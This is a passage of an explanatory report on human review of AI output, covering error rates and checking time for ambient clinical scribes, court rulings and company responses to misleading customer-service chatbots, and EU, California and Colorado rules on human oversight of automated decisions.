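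Hospitals can also test a product on their own doctors first. UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, ran a two-month pilot of note-drafting software in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the short survey that its staff and AI Oversight Committee wrote for doctors to rate the drafts. *Ambient AI Scribe Technology and Perceived Documentation Efficiency Among Surgeons* reports that surgeons at Vanderbilt University Medical Center received training in patient consent and in editing AI notes before the full rollout.

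### From conversation to signed note

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the visit note. It transcribes the conversation, and a language model sorts the content into sections such as the history of the illness, the doctor's impression of what is wrong, and the treatment plan. The doctor reads, edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

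In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) studied doctors' edits to 248 AI-drafted notes at a Melbourne hospital. The doctors made 1,143 changes, and 76% of them were additions. Most of the added material, including 81% of the additions to the history section, was already in the transcript, but the scribe had left it out of the note. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which covered 62,811 note sections from two vendors, doctors instead deleted more sentences (216,199) than they added (165,939).

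The review *For the record* points out that omissions are harder to notice than wrong text because the doctor has to recognise that something is absent. If a patient mentions a childhood reaction to penicillin and the draft leaves it out, nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### Errors in the drafts

At UC Davis, 31 volunteer doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes, invented content in 11.5%, and material wrongly carried over from the conversation in 9.3%. In 19 notes (5.3%), the doctor thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that serious.

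These doctors were rating their own visits, usually a few hours later, and may have missed things they had forgotten. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead compared notes with full transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had an AI model search the resulting 565 notes for errors. The same model and one from another company then reviewed each suspected error rated important enough, with instructions to refute it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The review upheld at least one error in 31.3% of notes. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

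Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors they checked, so most of the errors are probably real. The total is much less certain, because the share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the reviewing models applied. The lead author lists an address at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so he may benefit if hospitals worry about accuracy, though the study doesn't test any of its authors' products.

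Doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that reported invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes for the same visits. A columnist in The American Bazaar (2026) complains that scribe companies advertise satisfaction scores but don't clearly disclose error rates. Some now do, but Fox and colleagues found that none of the vendor evaluations they cite publishes its full method. Without it, a hospital can't tell whether a lower error rate means a better product or a more lenient count.

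### What doctors catch before signing

The patient's safety depends on the errors that remain after the doctor signs, which are hard to measure. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes a small test. One AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from it removed them, and the least experienced doctor left them in. One invented procedure is far too little to establish how often doctors catch such errors, but a doctor who treated the patient should easily catch this kind.

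The amount doctors edit AI-written notes is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. UC Davis doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. This doesn't prove carelessness, since they had found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they rated. Individual doctors' average amount of editing ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, probably more because of writing style than errors.

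A change in the share of unedited notes could be more informative than the share at any one time. UC Davis wants to monitor this share for early signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant, which would be a good use of an audit trail. But because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes.

Included Health, a telehealth company, built its own scribe and evaluated the drafts by comparing them with the notes that clinicians submitted. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) treats those notes as correct because the company requires clinicians to review every draft thoroughly. An error that a clinician missed would therefore count as accurate.

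### Time saved and time to check

Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save doctors time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 doctors in 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or neither for two months. Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. In surveys they reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. Nabla announced the results under the headline *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025).

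Other studies also found modest savings:

- A randomised trial described in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* found 0.36 fewer hours of documentation a day, or about 22 minutes, with no loss of note quality.
- In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, the record system showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day among frequent users. Most doctors had reported saving hours a week.
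- An observational study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, associated scribe use with 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation per patient, or about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients.

Careful checking could use up these savings. *For the record* reports a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft, which comes to 90 minutes for 20 patients. By comparison, the emergency doctors spent less than three minutes per patient on all their on-shift documentation when they used the scribe. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough.

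In the Melbourne study, Akhlaghi and colleagues calculated a saving of 7.1 hours from average typing and reading speeds, without timing anyone. They allowed about 45 seconds to read each draft and no time to compare it with the transcript. Another 103 seconds of checking per note would cancel the saving. NexusMD.Ai supplied the scribe and is also listed among the authors' affiliations.

### Advice a doctor can review

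Decision-support software suggests a diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of this software as a medical device, and the vendor may need its clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for health professionals that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
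2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports the professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026, replacing a 6 January version) gives an example of software that lists treatment options for a patient with advanced kidney disease. The software also shows the doctor the practice guidelines behind the options, how the patient's results match each guideline's criteria, and a notice if any expected data are missing. The vendor explains in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The doctor then has specific grounds for disagreeing, such as an out-of-date blood test.

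In the guidance, FDA also says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review its reasoning. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A program can therefore avoid FDA enforcement if it estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, weight and smoking history, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

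In other respects the 2026 revision is looser than the 2022 guidance. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that FDA used to treat software that gave a single specific answer as a device. FDA now declines to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Vendors can also disclose less about their algorithms. The article notes that FDA made these changes without public comment, and warns that risk scores could endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated. It covers the 6 January version, but the later text keeps both changes. Shorter explanations may help a busy doctor, but a single answer leaves no alternatives to weigh.

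This exemption gives vendors a reason to add features for clinician review even if no hospital asks for them, because vendors can then start selling without the cost and delay of FDA review. A legal commentary in The National Law Review advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest "above all" in labelling and screens that support independent clinical judgment. Standard AI contracts give vendors little such incentive to help reviewers.

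But the fourth condition concerns what the software is designed to let doctors do, not whether they do it. FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum rate at which doctors must catch the software's errors. A vendor could qualify for the exemption with a clear explanation panel that hardly anyone opens. The exemption also removes FDA's own check before sale, which leaves more of the checking to the doctor.

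### Laws that name the reviewer

A health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment may save money while harming the patient. Under the buyer's calculation set out earlier, the insurer has little reason to pay for careful review, so legislators have more reason to require it.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other health professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). According to the bill author's California Senate page, this covers decisions to deny, delay or modify care. Insurers can therefore use software to gather records and suggest a decision, but they must send a proposed denial to one of these professionals. If the rule covers only those decisions, insurers could perhaps let software approve requests.

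Licensed clinicians already approved and denied requests before SB 1120, according to the summary of existing law in California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The bill applied that arrangement to AI and added disclosure and audit requirements, which Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* lists. In November 2024, Molina Healthcare told its network of doctors that qualified professionals must make medical decisions instead of relying solely on AI (*Senate Bill (SB) 1120 (Becker) Health Care Coverage* (2024)). The notice doesn't show whether the insurer's reviewers now spend longer on each denial.

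Since September 2025, Texas's S.B. 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, to tell their patients they are using it and to review all AI-created records under Texas Medical Board standards. Civil penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and a practitioner with three or more violations can lose their licence. Because the law applies to diagnostic uses, it may not cover an AI scribe that only writes up what the doctor said.

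An earlier version of the Texas bill would have required doctors to review these records "to ensure that the data is accurate". The final wording is more lenient toward a doctor who followed the Board's standards and still missed an error. It also makes proof of review more valuable, so Texas hospitals have a reason to want software that records who reviewed a note and when. So far, the law has most clearly affected the advice doctors receive. The malpractice insurer TMLT explains the new duties in *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, and the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law doesn't specify how to tell patients about AI use.

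### Who answers for an error in a signed note

Defenders of sign-off say the doctor is the patient's best protection. John Mafi, the UCLA trial's senior author, says in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that the technology needs "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". The doctor was in the room and knows whether anyone applied a splint. Personal liability also gives the doctor a reason to read the note before signing it.

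The objection to sign-off is that it can make the doctor a moral crumple zone, answerable for errors that nobody could find in the time allowed. Even a doctor with plenty of time would miss some errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that, in simulated visits, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. Of the 10 errors in which the interpreter misreported the patient's words, the scribes repeated 8 and 10. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't correct those errors by rereading the draft. But the doctor would probably have made the same mistakes when writing the note by hand, so the scribe did not create this problem.

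Negligence law partly answers the objection, because it requires reasonable care, not perfection. A doctor who missed an error that no competent colleague would have found should have a defence. The harder case is an error the doctor could have found in four minutes but not in 45 seconds. A patient could then blame the doctor for signing, the hospital for the schedule, or both. In court, the signature is easier to prove than the pressure of the schedule. Hospitals could reduce this unfairness by measuring how long a proper check takes and scheduling time for it.

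Doctors could also use their limited review time better if they knew where errors were likely. Fox and colleagues found that errors clustered around allergy and medication details, invented patient identities, and examinations that never took place. A vendor could make its scribe leave the examination section blank for telephone visits, which would give doctors more time to check allergies and medications.

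## Customer-service chatbots and the return of human agents

A chatbot's answer usually reaches the customer before anyone at the company has seen it, whereas a doctor reads an AI-drafted note before signing it. The company may learn of a mistake only when the customer complains. Some companies have had to answer in court for such mistakes, and those that lost mostly set about correcting the chatbot. A few companies have hired human agents again after handing much of the work to AI, but for reasons other than losing in court.

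### A refund after a funeral

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline didn't accept such requests after travel. Moffatt paid full price, applied within a week and got no refund.

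The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that Air Canada's staff had two chances to correct the chatbot's error. Moffatt phoned the airline on the first day, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee explained whether passengers could claim it afterwards. In February 2023, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still didn't pay the refund, although it later claimed to have offered a C$200 coupon.

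Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement and the customer reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

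He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. He seems to have added up the fares wrongly, so Moffatt probably got $20 too little. The two tickets he itemises cost $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 he used, and would have cost $969.48 at the reduced fare, not $979.48.

The decision gives little guidance on how careful a company has to be, because Air Canada provided no information about its chatbot. Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer who writes on computer law, suggests that the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot. He also cites a report that the chatbot wasn't built with AI. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the same possibility. If the chatbot didn't use AI, the mistake may have been an out-of-date script.

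### Why other lawyers cite it

Courts generally have to follow the courts above them, and the tribunal is near the bottom of that hierarchy. It handles some legal claims of up to $5,000 online, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Lawyers elsewhere still cite the decision. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, call it instructive for South Africa, where no reported case has tested the point. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says an English court would probably approach a similar dispute in much the same way.

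Part of the reason is that Rivers applied ordinary rules that many legal systems share. There was also very little else to cite; the German lawyer Bahr described the ruling as one of the few decisions anywhere on liability for what a chatbot tells people. But Rivers decided only that one airline had been careless, and a small-claims tribunal can't establish liability for anyone else. Some summaries overstate the ruling. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, writes that it "established" companies' liability for their AI systems' statements.

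### The German rulings

The most similar later case comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. It concerns Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose two managing directors appear on reality television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered an appointment. Neither had completed specialist training, and the website itself had never claimed that they had.

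The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and won in May 2026. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers involved no human decision. The judges treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct because Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and controlled how it communicated. Their main evidence was how easily Aesthetify changed the chatbot after a warning letter. The company switched it off, instructed it to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to suppress that word in its answers. The court reasoned that the company could have done this before launch.

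Aesthetify also argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes. The judges disagreed and added that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust the answers.

The order bans the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and requires Aesthetify to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Aesthetify said an outside firm had built the chatbot, but the court held Aesthetify responsible for its contractor's work too. Aesthetify could try to recover money from such a firm, subject to any liability cap in their contract.

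Moffatt had to prove a loss, but the association didn't need to find a customer who had lost anything. Lawsuits by associations are therefore useful when a chatbot misleads many people slightly and none of them would bother to sue.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability in practice for chatbot statements on company websites. Records of careful testing might win a company's case under the negligence rule in *Moffatt*, but they would do little to help under strict liability if the chatbot's answer was false. A move to strict liability would therefore give companies less reason to buy audit trails and more reason to spend the money on accuracy.

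A Munich court went further in a case outside customer service. Its ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2026) treats Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content, without the legal protections for search engines and hosts. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling and accept that liability could make some AI services unprofitable. A company that fears being sued can withdraw its chatbot instead of paying someone to supervise it.

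There are still very few such rulings. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision in June 2026, and the Hamm judgment could change on appeal. So far, the rulings have mostly led to better control of the software. McMillan advised companies to test their chatbots, keep them simple, add disclaimers and consider settling disputes out of court, but didn't suggest having a person read the answers.

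### Customers who leave without suing

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. One asked customer support and got an email from "Sam" that described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature", eWeek reports. Sam was an AI system and had invented the policy. The news spread among developers, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune.

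Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell corrected the answer on Reddit. According to an account reposted by AI Global Tech (2025), he later said that a change meant to improve security had caused the logouts and that the company had refunded the user. Cursor also began labelling AI replies to support emails, but kept AI as the first filter.

Cursor had a strong reason to act without a court order because its customers were software developers, who could compare experiences in public and cancel within minutes. An airline passenger with a funeral to attend has less choice. But the threat of losing customers didn't lead to a review of each answer either. A label warns customers to be careful but leaves them to check the answer, even though they know the least about the company's policies.

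### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the usual example of a company that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it claimed that its new chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Fortune (2024) reports that Klarna also claimed a 25% drop in repeat inquiries and expected profit to improve by $40 million that year.

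In 2025 Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again. It sought students, people in rural areas and loyal Klarna users who could work remotely. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as wanting customers to know "there will always be a human if you want". Siemiatkowski gave the brand and the quality of support as his reasons, and Tech.co links the change to reports of poor support and unhappy customers.

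He has also disputed that it was a reversal. OODA Loop reports his explanation that Klarna was hiring people for more demanding conversations, which it had previously outsourced, while giving the AI more work overall. Later figures support his claim about the AI's workload. By November 2025 Klarna was claiming that the chatbot did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). These are the company's own estimates, but they don't suggest a return to human agents.

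In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that nobody at Klarna had lost their job to the chatbot. He explained that the company had cut outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled (CX Foundation, 2026). That explanation does not cover what happened to the outsourced agents. Klarna's total workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 through layoffs and departures, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Both accounts can be true if the layoffs were in other departments or came before the chatbot.

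Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year (Fortune (2026)). If Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 in about two years, so it could replace roughly half of them and still get there by 2030. Some of the replacements could be service agents. Headcount doesn't show whether customers can now reach a person more easily, particularly because outsourced agents were never on the payroll.

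### A labour dispute in Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service positions after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts and said that calls were rising. In response, the bank apologised in August and withdrew the cuts, conceding that the positions were not redundant.

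The bank had misjudged how much work was left for its staff. This is evidence about whether the voice bot could replace staff, but it doesn't show that the bot gave wrong answers or that the bank wanted people to check its answers. The union was concerned with its members' jobs, though customers who would otherwise have waited longer on the phone probably benefited too.

### Forecasts of rehiring

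Most customer-service departments haven't cut staff because of AI, so Klarna and the Australian bank are not typical. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in autumn 2025, and only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI. In a later release from the same survey, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to by early 2027, 63% were shrinking their frontline staff gradually as people left, and 85% were giving agents new duties. The 63% is hard to reconcile with Gartner's earlier statement that most leaders reported steady headcount, unless many of those reductions were only beginning.

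Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. The announcement gives no count of companies that have already done so. If half of the 20% rehired, they would make up about 32 of the 321 departments. The new job titles would make the forecast hard to check, since a company could hire "customer success advisers" and deny that it had reversed its job cuts.

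### A way out when the chatbot fails

Gartner surveyed 3,566 consumers and business buyers in February and March 2026, and 87% said it was essential that companies using generative AI for customer service let them reach a human agent (Gartner, 2026). Those unwilling to use AI for support most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

Going by the published results, Gartner doesn't appear to have asked customers to pay for access to a human agent, and its own figures suggest that stated preferences can be a poor guide to behavior. While 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one, only 7% had used one in their latest contact with customer service (Gartner, 2026). Some of that gap must come from companies that had no chatbot. A firmer reason for a company to provide a human agent is that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again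 after a bad experience. If customers can't get out of a failing chat, the company may lose the savings it expected from the software.

These customers want a person to turn to after the chatbot has failed, which is much cheaper to provide than having a person check each answer before it goes out. Siemiatkowski said the Klarna chatbot handled 1.3 million cases a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people. If a reviewer spent one minute on each case, Klarna would need about 135 full-time reviewers working 160 hours a month. Their wages would leave most of the saving intact, but customers would have to wait for the reviewer. In 2024 Klarna said the chatbot's conversations averaged two minutes, compared with 11 before, so even a one-minute wait before each reply could cancel much of the time saved.

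Access to a person works well when customers notice a failure, such as a chatbot misunderstanding the question or repeating itself, but badly when the chatbot gives a plausible false answer, because a satisfied customer has no reason to ask for help. Moffatt spoke to a person on the first day and still bought the tickets. Software that compared the chatbot's reply with the linked policy page would have had a better chance of catching such an error than a human agent waiting for a call.

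Gartner advises companies to let the chatbot answer only when its confidence is high, and otherwise to transfer the customer to a person, along with the information already collected. This can work without the customer spotting the problem, provided the chatbot's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

EU Directive 2023/2673, which applies from June 2026, gives consumers buying financial services at a distance the right to obtain human intervention on request when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. They have this right before entering the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive doesn't require the seller to have anyone check the chatbot's answers.

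Existing duties can also require a handover even if the customer never asks for one. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a message to a chatbot may invoke a legal right, for example by disputing a transaction, and so start a process with a deadline. If the chatbot replies but doesn't pass the message on, the company could miss the deadline even if every answer was accurate. To prevent this, the software has to recognise such messages and send them to an employee with the power to act on them. Air Canada's employee recognised the mistake a year before the tribunal's decision, but Moffatt still had to bring a claim to get the money.

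## Laws that require human oversight

Laws that require human oversight of AI mostly concern decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. A rejected applicant usually has no contract with the AI vendor and rarely learns what the software did, so the vendor and the deployer may face few consequences for a mistake. The European Union, California and Colorado have all passed such laws, but the laws put the duty on different companies and accept different proof of compliance.

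### What the EU AI Act asks of vendors and deployers

The EU AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that processes supplier invoices would probably fall outside this group. But if the furniture maker opened a workshop in Ireland and bought software to rank 200 applicants for a machinist's job, that software would be high-risk. Under the Act, the software's vendor would be the "provider" and the furniture maker would be the "deployer".

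Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces with the 2026 amendments, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The reviewers must be able to do five things, which the vendor has to turn into features:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions. The ranking tool could warn that it is unreliable for applicants who trained abroad, and alert the recruiter if scores suddenly shift.
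- Stay aware of automation bias. The tool could ask for the recruiter's own opinion before it reveals the ranking.
- Interpret the output correctly. It could show its confidence in each score and the parts of the CV that affected it.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output. The recruiter needs a control that puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist.
- Intervene or stop the system. Article 14 suggests a "stop" button that brings it to a safe halt, which matters more if the tool also emails the rejections.

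Article 14 lets a vendor build a safeguard into the product, describe one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A vendor could therefore give part of the work back to the furniture maker by telling it to have somebody read every rejected CV. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to Article 14 that may help companies choose among these options.

Article 14 doesn't generally require an approval step. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

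Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the results, so the ranking tool's log doesn't have to show who rejected an applicant, how long they took or what was on their screen. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and an applicant who complains later than that may be too late to have the log checked.

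The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises the furniture maker's own duties under Article 26. It must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reinstate an applicant lacks that authority. The furniture maker therefore has a reason to ask for role permissions that let reviewers act on their own judgement.

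For recruitment software and most other stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own product and keeps technical documents for the authorities to inspect. A provider or deployer that breaks these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

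These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation that amended the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, which would include the ranking tool, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

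If the Act was the main reason for building review features, some vendors should have slowed that work after July. There is little public evidence of whether they did. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause, and Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, tells insurers that the delay "isn't a reprieve". These warnings suggest that advisers expect some clients to relax, though Monitaur also has a commercial motive for its warning. Vendors are unlikely to announce that they have stopped work on oversight, so the lack of such announcements doesn't show that the work has continued.

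Colorado's legislature repealed the state's first AI law before it took effect, which shows why a buyer might wait. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It would have required annual impact assessments and offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advises companies to keep the programmes they built to earn that defence as good governance, but adds that the statute "no longer rewards" them. A cautious buyer would therefore probably prefer features with other uses, such as logs, to features designed for one statute.

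### When a human decision counts as real

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

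Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies are tempted to put a person at the end of the process and claim that the article doesn't apply. To prevent this, European data-protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

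Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown how qualified or knowledgeable the reviewers were. Uber needed evidence of what its staff knew and what they examined, which a log of names and times would not have provided.

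Article 22 usually binds the deployer, but it can also apply to a vendor. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that only the lender made a decision. Vendors of scores therefore have a reason to care whether their customers' staff ever disagree with the scores. Fines for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can also claim compensation.

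### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulations let businesses avoid other duties by using human review. From 1 January 2027, the regulations cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million a year, and to smaller ones that handle or sell a lot of personal data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that software is covered only if the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

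A business without such a reviewer must tell people about the software in advance. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions, including one for some hiring tools. For a business with few decisions to make, paying a reviewer may be cheaper than running a second process for people who opt out. Because having a reviewer exempts a business from these requirements, it also has a reason to exaggerate how much its reviewers do. Under rates set in 2025, the penalty for a violation is up to about $2,700, or $8,000 if it is intentional.

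The second law covers discipline and dismissal. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. Employers, including public bodies, may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the system's output if that person can't. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that a human reviewed the decision.

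The reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but may also use the same data that produced the output. If a broken scanner makes a warehouse worker look idle for an hour, a reviewer who checks only the scanner data will confirm the mistake. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer can argue that it never needed a reviewer.

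Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system, so a stored record of the corroboration is valuable. The fine is only $500 per violation. If a careful check takes an hour and costs $60, the fine alone justifies the check only if the employer's chance of paying it is above 12%. Lawyers' fees and punitive damages could make a court case much more expensive. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the labour commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law.

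This law places no duty on the vendor and does not protect many of the people affected by such software. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that a version Newsom vetoed in 2025 also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, so the enacted law would not help drivers like those in the Uber case if they are contractors. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom called the earlier bill's restrictions "overly broad" and objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools".

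### Colorado's review on request

Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services, but exempts many insurers and healthcare organisations. Someone who suffers an adverse outcome that AI materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law doesn't require a person to review a decision before it takes effect.

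Reviewing decisions only when someone asks takes much less time than reviewing every decision. If an employer's software rejects 10,000 applicants a year and 5% of them ask for a half-hour review, reviewers spend 250 hours instead of 5,000. But the applicants who ask may not be the ones the software misjudged.

Colorado sets a higher standard for human review than California does for dismissals. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs to know the main factors behind the output. The vendor must disclose the tool's known limitations and, where applicable, provide instructions for human review, so it has a reason to build explanations into the product.

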